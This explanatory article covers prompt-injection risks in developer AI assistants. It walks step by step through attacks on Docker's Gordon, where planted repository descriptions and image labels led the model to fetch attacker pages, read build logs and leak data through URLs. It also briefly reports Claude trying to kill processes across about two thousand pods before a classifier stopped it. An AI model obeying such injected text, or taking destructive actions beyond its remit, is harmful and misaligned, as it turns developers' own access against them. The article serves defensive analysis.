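# Security of AI assistants built into developer tools and container platforms

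## What a developer's assistant can reach and how outsiders can instruct it

AI assistants for software developers are language models that vendors build into tools developers already use, including code editors such as Cursor, code hosts such as GitHub and GitLab, build systems, and Docker Desktop, an application for running containers. Developers ask these assistants to explain unfamiliar code, find out why a build failed and, increasingly, repair it. For that work, an assistant needs access to the developer's files and often to the command line. It also has to read a lot of text that the developer did not write, such as documentation, bug reports and other people's code. During 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed in many products that an outsider who controls some of that text can sometimes steer the assistant and use the developer's own access against the developer.

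### Completion, chat and tool calls

A code-completion tool sends the lines around the cursor to a model and displays a suggested continuation, which the developer accepts or ignores. A chat assistant answers questions, and the software around it attaches context to each one, such as the open file or an error message. Its answer may be wrong or manipulated, but its recommendations take effect only if the developer carries them out. Newer products, which researchers usually call coding agents, also act through tool calls. In a tool call, the model requests an action, such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page, and the surrounding software carries it out.

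Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, divide such an agent into a model, a set of tools and a harness, the ordinary program that runs the loop connecting them. Suppose a developer asks why a program stops as soon as it starts. The harness assembles the context, a text made up of the vendor's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the question. The model reads the context and produces a proposal, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. In this case, the proposal names the file-reading tool and gives the location of the program's log. The harness runs the tool, adds the log to the end of the context and passes the whole context back to the model, which may then propose opening a configuration file. The loop continues until the model produces plain prose instead of a proposal, and the harness displays that prose as the answer. If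 the product has an approval prompt, a dialog that asks the user to allow a tool call, it appears before the harness runs the tool.

So the model never acts on the machine directly. But each tool's output is added to the same context as the developer's question, and the model reads all of it before proposing the next call.

Some of an assistant's tools are built into the product, and others come through MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside programs called MCP servers. Each server supplies a list of its tools with descriptions, and the model can propose calls to them just as it does with the built-in ones. A developer might connect servers for a bug tracker, a database and email, each from a different supplier.

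### What the machine holds

A container is a program, or a small group of programs, that runs on a shared operating system with its own view of files and network. It starts from an image, a packaged file system that holds everything the program needs and some descriptive metadata. Developers usually download an image from a registry, a server that stores images (Docker Hub is the best-known public one), and add their own code on top. Members of the public can publish images there and write their descriptions. The Docker daemon is the background program that builds images and starts containers on request.

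A working developer's machine typically holds:

- source code, including private projects, and in the version history sometimes passwords that someone saved by mistake and later deleted
- SSH keys, files that log their owner in to servers and code hosts without a password
- cloud keys, often in plain text, either in a standard place such as `~/.aws/credentials` or in a project's `.env` file
- environment variables, named values that a program inherits from whatever started it, and a common place for API tokens
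- container images and build logs, which can contain internal code and configuration
- control of the Docker daemon, which on a standard Linux installation runs with administrator rights. Anyone who can give it orders can start a container with the machine's whole disk attached, and so read or change any file. On Mac and Windows, Docker Desktop keeps the daemon inside a virtual machine, which limits the reach to that virtual machine and the folders the developer shares with it.

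An operating system decides whether a program may open a file mainly by checking which user account the program runs under, not what the program is for or what prompted it to open the file. When a developer starts an editor, the editor runs under the developer's account, and so do the assistant's harness inside it and every command the harness runs. There are exceptions, such as macOS asking before a program opens certain folders, but they don't cover the files where keys are usually stored. Bouras and colleagues call this arrangement ambient authority, in which naming a resource is enough to act on it. For an assistant on a code host, which runs on the vendor's servers, the equivalent of the home directory is everything the user's account can read.

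Rules inside the assistant's own tools limit its access less than one might hope. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Google's Antigravity editor in November 2025. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to a `.env` file containing AWS keys because the project's settings excluded that file. The model then used a shell command to print the file, and the operating system treated the command as an ordinary request from the developer's account.

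### Indirect prompt injection

An outsider can trigger such requests by indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that the assistant will read. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2023. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of the source and needs no access to the conversation. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to be able to put text somewhere the agent will look. Bouras and colleagues list such places for a coding agent: the project's README, instruction files that the harness loads automatically, comments in source code, and the output of commands such as test runs.

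A model may follow instructions from such places because nothing inside it enforces a separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. The attack resembles SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database engine never treats the contents as a command. A language model, however, receives the vendor's instructions, the question and the CV as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts what comes next.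 Developers can make the attack less likely to succeed by marking which parts are data and training the model to give them less weight, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate it in the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

It is hard to say how low the odds are now. Published success rates range from zero to 84%, a figure Bouras and colleagues cite from an earlier study of coding editors. Much of the spread comes from differences in what each test counted.

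*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test, a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, mostly from 2025. Every model failed, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rate across the coding scenarios was 2.51%. An attempt succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also kept it out of its final reply to the user. The organisers call these rates an upper bound, since participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the count of attempts includes participants' failed drafts, which makes the models look more secure. Participants eventually beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, which is probably the more relevant figure for a patient attacker.

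More recent results are mixed. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tried 30 standard cases and reports success in 23.3% of them against OpenAI's Codex and 16.7% against Anthropic's Claude Code, a difference of only two cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, a setting in which an automated classifier screens tool calls in place of the user. Without the classifier, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models. But the attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, and the scenarios reached the agents through a set of browser tools, which is not how a poisoned README arrives. Anthropic writes that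 auto mode does not eliminate risk. Willison wants independent confirmation, and doubts that any classifier could catch a malicious package whose test instructions call for a second, data-stealing package as an innocent-looking setup step.

Newer models seem much harder to fool with familiar kinds of attack, but none of these tests measures what a determined attacker could achieve against a particular product. An attacker who can publish any number of packages or bug reports needs only one to work.

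### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the debugging output replaced the company's billing records.

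Hardy concluded that the compiler failed because it held authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. He could not find a faulty line in its code. His remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. If the compiler had required a capability instead of a file name, the user could not have supplied one for the billing file.

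A coding assistant closely fits the confused deputy pattern. The harness holds the developer's privileges, the model chooses which files and commands to use them on, and an outsider with no rights on the machine influences that choice through a README. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each, but nobody can find the equivalent parts inside a model. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends restricting what the system can do over trying to keep bad text away from it. He passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

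Bouras and colleagues tested a remedy related to Hardy's. Their harness fixes the permitted files and commands before the model reads any file contents from the project, and gives each sub-agent access to only some of them. Injected actions ran in 3 of 75 trials, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under looser schemes, and the agents completed about as many repairs. The test covered only five tasks, all in Python. The harness works by blocking the tool calls that result from injected instructions; it does not make the model less likely to follow those instructions.

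### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025) offers a more practical test for data theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, arguing that an attacker can steal data through an assistant that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

A developer might keep a cloud key in a file in the home directory and ask the assistant how to install an open-source library. The assistant fetches the library's README, where the library's author has added instructions for AI assistants to read the key file and then open a page on the author's server, with the key in the web address. If the model complies, the harness makes one tool call to read the file and another to fetch the page, and the author finds the key in the server's log. The developer may see only correct installation steps.

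Any one of three changes would prevent the theft, even with a model that would follow the paragraph's instructions completely. If the key is not on the machine, the model has nothing to send. If the assistant reads only text that the developer wrote, the paragraph never enters the context. If the harness can fetch the README but cannot send anything to an outside address, the key gets no further than the conversation.

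A developer's assistant can rarely avoid untrusted content, because much of its job is reading other people's code. Untrusted content can also reach it through the user. InfoQ (2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a malicious instruction, and the assistant sent out AWS credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. According to Forkast, it read them from `~/.aws/credentials`, where any program would look for them.

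Willison considers the outward channel generally the easiest of the three to remove, but finding every such channel can be hard. An assistant can send data out by fetching a page, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click, because the address can carry data. In July 2026 Willison described an attack on Anthropic's Claude chat product, which could open only addresses that the user had typed or that had already appeared in its search results or fetched pages. Ayush Paul built a site with links for the letters of the alphabet and induced the model to spell out the user's name by following them one at a time. Anthropic has since closed that route.

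With MCP, a developer can easily assemble all three conditions without noticing, by adding private data with one server and an outward channel with another. Sometimes a single server is enough, as in Willison's example of GitHub's official server, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read. *Ask Gordon, Meet the Attacker* (Cohen, 2025) reports that Docker's Gordon also met the three conditions. GitLab's assistant Duo met them too, in the case Willison describes in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*.

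### Damage without an outward channel

Willison's conditions concern data theft, and an assistant that passes his test can still do a great deal of harm. If the README in the example had told the assistant to delete the project or erase the developer's container data, cutting off the network would not have helped. *SkillShield* (2026) lists deleted files, escalated privileges and installed backdoors among the consequences of a successful injection against a coding agent. An attacker who wants to delete data needs only untrusted content and a tool that can write files or run commands. The assistant doesn't have to read private data or send anything off the machine.

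A backdoor is worse in one way, because the developer may ship it to users. Bouras and colleagues describe a test file that prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the build will work again once someone replaces the old key in the source code. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can forge login tokens for the finished product if the assistant makes the edit and the developer commits it. The only tool call is an edit to an ordinary source file, which is what the developer asked the assistant to do.

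An assistant can cause damage without an attacker. Anthropic reports that during one of its own long sessions, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of GPUs' worth of training jobs, before the classifier stopped it. Willison treats accidents like this and prompt injection as separate safety problems, and worries more about injection. The same access makes both serious. David C's yardstick is more useful here than the three conditions. It assumes that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker using the assistant's tools directly.

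## Docker's Gordon: hidden instructions in image labels and repository descriptions

Gordon, which Docker called Ask Gordon in 2025, is an assistant that answers questions about containers and can act on them. Two security firms, Pillar Security and Noma Security, found that anyone could steer it by publishing text. Pillar put its text in the description of a repository (a named collection of images) on Docker Hub, and Noma put its text in a label inside an image. Docker fixed both flaws in one release in November 2025.

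### Gordon as a beta product

Docker recruited testers with Docker Desktop 4.37 or later through a forum post, *Good News for Docker Enthusiasts! Join the Ask Gordon Beta Program!* Testers could use Gordon through a chat view in Docker Desktop or by typing `docker ai` and a question at the command line. Docker's *Meet Gordon* describes a client on the user's machine and a backend on Docker's servers. On the command line, the client could read the directory where the user started it, while Docker Desktop asked the user to choose a directory when a question required one.

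Users did not have to choose to share their images with Gordon. According to Docker's *Ask Gordon*, the assistant could view every image in the machine's local store, including images downloaded from a registry, and could send image metadata to the backend along with the user's question. Labels written by a stranger could therefore reach the model as a routine part of answering a question.

Docker's *Built-in tools in Gordon* lists the tools the model could call. `list_builds` and `build_logs` show past builds and their output, `inspect` returns the details of a container or image, and `fetch` retrieves a web page. Other tools could do more damage. One gives access to the whole Docker command line, another runs shell commands, and others delete images or volumes (the storage where containers keep lasting data). Users could switch off tools individually. According to Docker's release notes,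 version 4.42.0 in June 2025 also gave Gordon access to more than 100 MCP servers by connecting it to the MCP Toolkit, Docker's feature for adding such servers.

An MCP gateway is an ordinary program that receives the model's tool calls and passes each one to the MCP server that can carry it out. Docker promotes its gateway partly as a security measure, because users can add checks that apply to every server behind it.

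### Pillar Security's repository description

Cohen, who works at Pillar, published the first of the two findings on 18 December 2025. The test began with a Docker Hub repository whose description contained a short pointer, a line telling the reader to fetch details from a web address. A user then asked Gordon to describe the repository. The attack ran as follows:

1. Gordon retrieved the description from Docker Hub, as the question required, and the pointer entered the model's context with the rest of the text.
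2. The model called `fetch` on the address in the pointer. The page there, on a server that the attacker controlled, held a longer set of instructions.
3. Following those instructions, the model called `list_builds` and `build_logs`.
4. The model combined the results with the conversation so far and requested another page from the attacker's server, with all of that text encoded in the web address.

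The sequence took seconds, and no approval prompt appeared. The user got the summary they had asked for. A capture service recorded the final request, which contained the full chat log and build metadata such as identifiers and statuses.

The harm from such a leak depends on what the developer's chats and build logs contain. A chat about a failing build may include error messages and configuration the developer pasted in. A build log records the output of each build step, which can include a password if a step is carelessly written. Hackread's *Docker Fixes ‘Ask Gordon’ AI Flaw That Enabled Metadata-Based Attacks* lists API keys and internal network details among the data an attacker could get within seconds. Cohen doesn't list either among the data captured in the test, so it is safer to read them as things some developers' logs might contain.

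An attacker who splits the instructions between Docker Hub and a linked page can keep the Docker Hub text short and unremarkable, and the link doesn't stand out because many legitimate descriptions also link to further details. The attacker can also rewrite the linked page at any time without changing anything on Docker Hub.

Cohen uses Pillar's own checklist, CFS (context, format and salience), to explain why the model complied. The pointer suited the task, looked like ordinary metadata, and was worded like a likely next step for the assistant. That explanation seems reasonable for this attack. Cohen also calls the checklist predictive and treats the result as real-world validation of it. But the evidence is a single success, explained by the firm that devised the checklist, and he reports no failed variants for comparison.

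### Would a list of allowed domains have helped?

A vendor can restrict a tool like `fetch` to a list of approved web domains. Cohen argues that such a list would not have protected Gordon, because the malicious instructions were on Docker Hub, the platform's own marketplace.

He is right about the first instruction. An assistant for Docker users has to read Docker Hub, so any usable list would include it. The list is used to filter pages by site, but knowing that a page is on Docker Hub reveals little about who wrote the text.

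Docker could have stopped at least the attack Cohen demonstrated by limiting `fetch` to its own domains and enforcing the limit in the software that runs the tool, so the claim that the attack would still have succeeded is too strong. The description contained only a pointer to the attacker's server, which supplied the working instructions and received the stolen data. With the limit in place, both requests would have failed, and the model would have seen only the pointer.

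An attacker could avoid the first blocked request by putting the full instructions in the description. Getting the data out is harder, because the attacker needs an approved domain where they can later read it. Large sites that let the public post material may offer one, so each such site that a vendor approves for convenience weakens the list of approved domains. Docker Hub itself might work, since Gordon has a tool for pushing images to a registry, but Cohen does not describe such an attack.

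A domain list therefore does little to prevent the injection, though it gives a fair amount of protection against the theft. It would also make the assistant less useful, because it could no longer look up documentation outside Docker's pages. A list attached to `fetch` restricts only that tool, and data can also leave when a chat window loads a picture, which mattered in Noma's attack.

### DockerDash: from an image label to a tool

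Noma Labs, Noma's research group, published *DockerDash: Two Attack Paths, One AI Supply Chain Crisis* in February 2026. It describes instructions hidden in an image label. Developers write labels in a Dockerfile, the file that specifies how Docker builds an image, normally to record details such as a version number or the maintainer's name.

The Hacker News, which received Noma's report directly, describes the attack. An attacker publishes an image with instructions in a label, and a developer asks Gordon about the image. Gordon reads the image's metadata, including every label, then follows the instructions and sends a tool request to the MCP gateway. The gateway treats the request as coming from a trusted source and invokes the tool, which runs with the developer's Docker privileges.

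DockerDash works without the developer ever starting the image. Normally, running an unknown image is the risky step, and the container is meant to confine its code. A careful developer might ask an assistant what an image contains before running it. In DockerDash, that question triggered the attack, and the resulting command ran outside the image's container.

Noma calls its technique "meta-context injection". NHIMG's *DockerDash exposes a context trust gap in MCP driven AI assistants*, a summary from a site about the security of machine accounts, contrasts this with prompt injection aimed directly at the model's instructions. This is the familiar distinction between indirect and direct prompt injection. Noma's and Pillar's attacks are both indirect prompt injection through metadata.

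### Why the gateway let the request through

Noma places much of the blame on the gateway. Its research lead, Sasi Levi, told The Hacker News that the gateway cannot distinguish descriptive metadata from a pre-authorised instruction. This is true, but the problem is harder to solve than that suggests, because the gateway receives a tool call, not the label.

Suppose an image label contains an instruction to stop a particular container. The model reads the label and produces a tool call with the container's name as its argument, just as it would if the developer had typed the request. Even careful inspection of the call at the gateway would not show where the instruction came from. The gateway wrongly treated requests from the model as requests from the user, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

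SecurityWeek's *DockerDash Flaw in Docker AI Assistant Leads to RCE, Data Theft* reports that Noma also found weaknesses in the assistant, which accepted all image metadata as safe context, and in the tools, which gave the assistant a broad view of the system. The gateway's assumption is probably the easiest of these weaknesses to correct, because the gateway is ordinary code that a programmer can change to refuse a request or ask the user first.

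The optional checks that Docker advertised for its gateway would have helped only a little, because none of them tests whether the developer wanted a tool call. One verifies the signature on an MCP server's image, which confirms that the tool is genuine. Another logs calls, which helps investigators afterwards. The third scans traffic for text that looks like a secret, so it might catch a cloud key being sent out, but probably not a list of containers or network names.

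Levi proposes "zero-trust validation" of all contextual data that reaches the model, but it's hard to see how this would work reliably for free text. An attacker can write a label that requests the container list in polite, ordinary English, and a filter would then have to distinguish descriptions from instructions, which the model itself failed to do. NHIMG offers the more practical advice of putting a separate policy decision between the model's output and the tool, with approval outside the model, so that the assistant cannot approve its own requests.

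### Command execution in one setting, data theft in the other

The effect of the same label depended on where the developer used Gordon. In the command-line and cloud setting, Gordon could run Docker commands that make changes, so Noma classified the result as remote code execution. Blueinfy's *DockerDash* (2026) and NHIMG both mention stopping containers. BeyondMachines' *Docker Patches Critical 'DockerDash' Flaw in Ask Gordon AI Assistant* also lists configuration changes and operating system commands. The worst case is a standard Linux installation, where anyone who controls the Docker daemon also controls the whole disk.

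According to Noma, Gordon had read-only permissions in Docker Desktop. The model might follow an instruction to stop a container just as readily there, but the surrounding software would not carry it out, which limited the damage whatever the label contained.

An attacker could steal data even when Gordon had read-only access, by having it place the text it collected in an outbound request. Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon* lists container configurations, environment variables, network settings, and installed MCP tools and images among the exposed data. The Hacker News adds the directories that the developer has shared with containers. The environment variables are the most serious item because they include API tokens. The rest would mainly help someone plan a second attack. Pillar's attack would also have worked against a read-only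 assistant, because it only had Gordon read build records and request web pages.

Noma reported that Gordon was read-only in Docker Desktop, but Docker's page on the built-in tools describes a single toolbox whose settings apply in both Docker Desktop and the command line. That toolbox includes tools for running shell commands and deleting volumes. Either Docker Desktop had a restriction that the page leaves out, or the tools changed between Noma's test and the page. All the reports of a read-only Docker Desktop trace back to Noma, and the release notes for the fix don't mention a difference between Docker Desktop and the command line.

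### What version 4.50.0 changed

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Noma reported DockerDash on 17 September 2025, Docker confirmed it on 13 October, and Docker released the fix in Docker Desktop 4.50.0 on 6 November, fifty days after the report. Cohen says the same release fixed the problem Pillar found. Pillar waited six weeks after the release to publish its account, and Noma waited about three months.

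The first of Docker's two changes was to have Gordon ask for confirmation before it runs any built-in or user-added MCP tool, according to the release notes. Cohen describes this change more narrowly, as covering sensitive calls and calls that reach the network.

In Pillar's attack, the first unexpected approval prompt would now appear when the model tries to fetch the second set of instructions. If the developer allows that, more prompts follow for reading the build records and for the request that sends the data out. In the command-line version of DockerDash, the prompt appears after the model requests a Docker command and before the command runs. In Docker Desktop, it appears before the tools collect any information.

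The second change stops Gordon from displaying images from user-supplied URLs. If injected instructions lead the model to include an image in its answer with private text in the URL, the chat window sends that text out as soon as it tries to load the image. This happens without a tool call, so a tool approval prompt would never appear, and Docker needed a separate fix. The change blocks one way of sending out data in the Docker Desktop version of DockerDash. It does not protect against the command-line version, which can do damage without sending anything out, and it would not have affected Pillar's attack, which used `fetch`.

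Docker had already had trouble displaying Gordon's answers. In the release notes for version 4.43.0, in July 2025, it warned that an answer containing HTML, the markup language of web pages, could break the Docker Desktop interface until the user deleted a settings file. Docker fixed the bug the next day. The bug did not leak data, but it suggests that the interface was treating some of the model's output as HTML instead of plain text.

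Neither of the November changes stops the model from reading a stranger's instructions or trying to follow them. After the update, Gordon still met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, but the user had to approve each tool call before it ran. Cohen's claim that the confirmation step alone "breaks the lethal trifecta", Willison's term for these conditions, is therefore overstated.

How well that protects users depends on what they notice. A request for build logs should look strange to someone who only asked for a description of a repository. A request to fetch further details looks much more natural, and according to Cohen's analysis, the pointer worked on the model because it looked natural. One mistaken approval could be enough to expose the chat history, which is already in the model's context and can be collected without another tool. Later cases in other products show that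 approval prompts can also mislead users.

Cohen names some alternatives that require less of the user. The assistant could refuse to follow outside addresses in metadata, or it could display metadata but never call a tool because of it. The first rule would have stopped his attack without any dialog, but an attacker could get around it by putting the full instructions in the description. The second would be stronger, but the software would have to identify which tool calls a description had prompted, and the gateway could not do that.

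### No CVE and no known victims

Neither flaw has a CVE identifier, and BeyondMachines lists both without one. Cohen says this is because Gordon was still in beta when Pillar reported the problem. Docker's release notes put the two changes under "Bug fixes and enhancements", although other releases have a separate security heading. Docker's list of security announcements has no entries for versions between 4.49.0 and 4.54.0.

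The announcement for 4.54.0 lists a CVE for a flaw that left expired access tokens in diagnostic files, which seems much less serious than letting an outsider run Docker commands through Gordon. Leaving beta features out of the CVE system may be a consistent policy, but the testers were running Gordon on their own machines with their own data. Companies often use CVE numbers to decide which updates are urgent, and because the Gordon flaw had none, CVE listings would not have shown them that 4.50.0 fixed a way to take over the assistant. Hackread describes Pillar's finding as "formally known as CWE-1427", but that number identifies a general category of software weakness and would not help anyone find an affected version.

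Without a CVE, there is no official severity score either. Cohen estimates the Pillar flaw at about 8.6 out of 10. BeyondMachines scores it 8.8 and DockerDash 9.8, while Noma rates DockerDash critical on the command line and high in Docker Desktop. The 9.8 looks too high, because DockerDash works only if the developer asks Gordon about the poisoned image, and CVSS 3.1 limits flaws that require action by the victim to 9.6. Pillar and Noma also have a commercial interest in the subject. Cloud Native Now's *Noma Security Identifies Security Flaw in Docker AI Assistant* notes that Noma sells a platform for securing AI tools, which is a reason for caution about Levi's remark in the same article that an IT environment has not been this easy to compromise since the field's early days.

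Nobody has reported an attack on a real user through either flaw. In its own test, Pillar sent data out of a working copy of Gordon, while The Hacker News presents the DockerDash chain as hypothetical. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a victim of Pillar's attack would have received a normal-looking summary and might never have noticed the attack.

Docker was more open about an earlier flaw, which it fixed in 2024, that let a malicious extension (an add-on for Docker Desktop) run code through its description. Docker gave the flaw a CVE, rated it critical and announced that no extension in its marketplace had exploited it. Its security announcements contain no similar assurance about the Docker Hub descriptions and labels that Gordon could read before November 2025.

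## What Gordon may do today and how Docker limits it

Docker has since rebuilt Gordon. Docker's *Gordon (Beta)* (2026) announced an updated version on 23 February 2026, and Gordon moved from beta to general release on 19 May with Docker Desktop 4.74.0. The new Gordon can do more on a developer's machine than the version Pillar and Noma tested, and Docker relies mostly on approval prompts to limit it. Those prompts cover less than Docker's launch announcement suggested, mainly because Gordon can read files without approval.

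### What Gordon can reach

Docker's *Gordon* lists four places to use the assistant: Docker Desktop, the `docker ai` command, repository pages on Docker Hub, and Docker's documentation site. On the two websites, Gordon has no access to the user's Docker environment. A developer can therefore ask about a stranger's repository there without exposing local files or build logs to instructions an attacker may have planted in the description. However, the Docker Hub version can hand a task over to Docker Desktop, and the local version has much wider access.

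According to Docker's *Gordon's capabilities*, Gordon can run shell commands on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions, read and write files, and fetch web pages. It can't use `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, unless the developer has granted it that access. Its web tool can't open pages that need a login, but its shell commands can use any logins the developer has saved. Docker doesn't limit Gordon to questions about containers. Gordon also helps with general programming, and NeuralTrust, a security vendor, got it to provide pizza recipes.

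Docker's *Data privacy and Gordon* says that Gordon can also see the state of the Docker daemon. This covers every image in the local store, running and stopped containers with their logs and configuration (including environment variables), volumes, networks and the build cache.

The user picks a working directory for each session, but this only sets the default location for file operations. When asked about one project, Gordon can still read files elsewhere, including other projects and the developer's SSH keys.

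Since version 4.68.0 in April 2026, Gordon has also had a persistent local memory for preferences and context. If injected text led Gordon to save an instruction, that instruction could come back in a later session, which might give an attacker an advantage the 2025 attacks lacked. As far as Docker's release notes show, nobody has demonstrated this on Gordon, but Docker's list of actions that need approval doesn't include saving a memory.

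### What needs approval

Docker's *Gordon's permission model* gives these defaults, as they stood at the start of August 2026:

| Action | Approval needed by default? |
|---|---|
| Running a command in the shell | Yes |
| Writing or changing a file | Yes |
| Fetching information from the internet | Yes |
| Reading files and listing directories, even outside the working directory | No |
| Searching Docker's documentation | No |
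| Analysing code or explaining errors | No |

Gordon needs approval to read container logs with `docker logs`, because that is a shell command, but it can read a log file on disk without approval.

Docker made a stronger promise in its launch post in May: "Every action requires your explicit go-ahead. Every time." According to the post, Gordon shows the user shell commands, file modifications and Docker operations before carrying them out. The promise roughly matches the table if reading a file doesn't count as an action, but many readers would assume it does.

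Stealing data involves reading it and getting it off the machine. Even in normal use, what Gordon reads leaves the machine, because outside AI providers process its requests. When Gordon reads a configuration file to answer a question, Docker removes the secrets it recognises, and the remaining text goes to a provider without an approval prompt.

The default may be looser than the November 2025 fix. In the release notes for 4.50.0, Docker announced confirmation before any built-in tool runs. Taken literally, this included the tools that read files.

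### One approval can cover a whole session

When a prompt appears, the user can approve the call, reject it, or approve the tool for the rest of the session. Docker's example shows how much the last option allows. A user asks Gordon to check the containers and clean up the stopped ones, and Gordon proposes `docker ps -a`, which only lists containers. The user approves the shell for the session, so no prompt appears when Gordon then runs `docker container prune -f`, which deletes every stopped container.

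The approval would cover any other shell command too, including one that uploads a file. Similarly, a user who approves the web tool for one page of documentation approves every later address in that conversation. The approval ends when the user closes the Gordon view, exits `docker ai` or starts a new conversation.

Gordon warns about destructive operations but doesn't block them. Docker advises users to back up important data first, which is sensible because version control can't restore a deleted volume.

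### Safety modes and rules

Version 4.86.0, released on 10 August 2026, replaced the old choice between approving one call and allowing everything with three modes, called Strict, Balanced and Autonomous. It also put a risk label on each request. Docker's release notes don't define the modes, but Docker's *Permissions* defines modes with the same names for Docker Agent, its software for running AI agents. The `docker ai` command hands its work to Docker Agent, so Gordon's modes probably work the same way:

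- Strict asks before every tool call, including those that only read.
- Balanced runs calls that Docker Agent labels safe, such as `ls` or a read-only tool, and asks about everything else.
- Autonomous runs everything without asking. This is auto-approve mode, which Docker's other pages call YOLO mode.

If that is right, only Strict mode does what Docker promised in its launch post. If nobody has chosen a mode, Docker Agent sessions keep the older default, which lets read-only tools run without approval and requires approval for everything else.

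The labels classify calls as safe, destructive or unknown based on the risk of damage, which is a poor guide to the risk of a leak. Reading a private key with a read-only tool changes nothing on the machine, so Balanced would allow it without a prompt.

Users can also restrict individual tools. According to Docker's *Configure Gordon's tools*, Gordon cannot use a disabled tool even with the user's approval. With allow and deny rules, a user can disable the shell but still allow `cat`, `grep` and `ls`, or keep the shell but deny `chown` and `chmod`, which change a file's owner and permissions. Docker added a tab for these rules in July, and they can apply to MCP tools as well as commands. In Docker Agent, a deny rule overrides an allow rule and still applies in Autonomous mode, where few other checks remain.

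Docker's documentation is inconsistent about allow rules. According to Gordon's configuration page, an allowed command still needs approval unless auto-approve mode is on, but in Docker Agent an allowed command runs without a prompt. It isn't clear which behavior has applied to Gordon since the August change, so it is safer to assume that an allow rule removes the prompt.

Rules that match a command's text are also easy to write too broadly. Docker Agent's documentation suggests `ls*` to allow commands that start with `ls`, and the star matches any characters, including spaces. Read literally, that rule would also allow `lsof`, a different program, or a line that starts with `ls` and continues with a second command. Docker's sample rules for a "safe" shell allow `find` with any arguments, and `find` can delete files. Deny rules tend to be too narrow. Blocking `curl`, a common download tool,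 leaves every other program that can open a network connection available.

Docker warns that these permissions are enforced on the user's side and are not a security boundary for untrusted agents. Gordon deserves the same caution, even though it is Docker's own product, because it may be following a stranger's instructions. For stronger isolation, Docker recommends running an agent in a sandbox.

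### Faults in the approval prompt

An approval prompt only helps if it shows what is about to happen, and Docker fixed several faults in Gordon's prompts during 2026. Before version 4.81.0 in July, the permission dialog blocked the chat, so users couldn't read Gordon's full message before deciding. In 4.85.0, on 3 August, Docker fixed a fault that let users approve file writes and edits without being shown the contents or changes. In 4.92.0, on 21 September, it fixed a shell approval dialog that showed a blank command.

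The August release also fixed a bug in plan mode, which restricts the tools Gordon can use. After the user's first message, the session silently switched back to build mode, with full tool access, while the screen still showed plan mode. Docker doesn't mention any loss of approval prompts, so risky calls may still have needed the user's approval. But a user who thought Gordon was only planning had less reason to read the requests carefully.

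Docker's MCP Toolkit lets users add outside tools. Until March, switching off every tool in a profile switched them all on instead.

Docker listed these fixes as ordinary bug fixes, without CVE identifiers. Cohen had said that Pillar's finding had no CVE because Gordon was in beta, but Gordon had left beta by the time Docker fixed the prompts and plan mode. The release notes don't record how many users ran into these faults or how long they lasted.

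Releasebot's *Docker Desktop Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Docker's notes, lists no further changes to Gordon's permissions in versions 4.97.0 through 4.99.0 (released 9 November 2026).

### Controls for organisations

Gordon is on by default for signed-in users, except in organisations with a Business subscription. These organisations have to ask Docker Support to activate it, and then an administrator has to turn it on. An individual can turn Gordon off by clearing "Enable Gordon" in the AI section of Docker Desktop's settings.

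Administrators can disable Gordon across an organisation through Settings Management, a Docker Business feature for controlling Docker Desktop options. Docker's *Settings reference* lists the option as "Enable Gordon", or `enableDockerAI` in a settings file, with the values Disabled, Enabled and Always Enabled. An administrator signs in to Docker Home, Docker's administration site, opens Settings Management under Docker Desktop, and creates a policy with the option set to Disabled. Docker requires the organisation to verify a web domain before its policies take effect.

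Administrators can instead place a file called `admin-settings.json` on each machine. Docker advises keeping it in a protected directory so that developers can't change the file. Docker Desktop ignores the file if the setup doesn't meet certain conditions, so it is worth checking a few machines to confirm that Gordon is gone. A Docker Home policy overrides the file. According to Docker's *What is Settings Management?*, developers cannot change a setting once it is in force.

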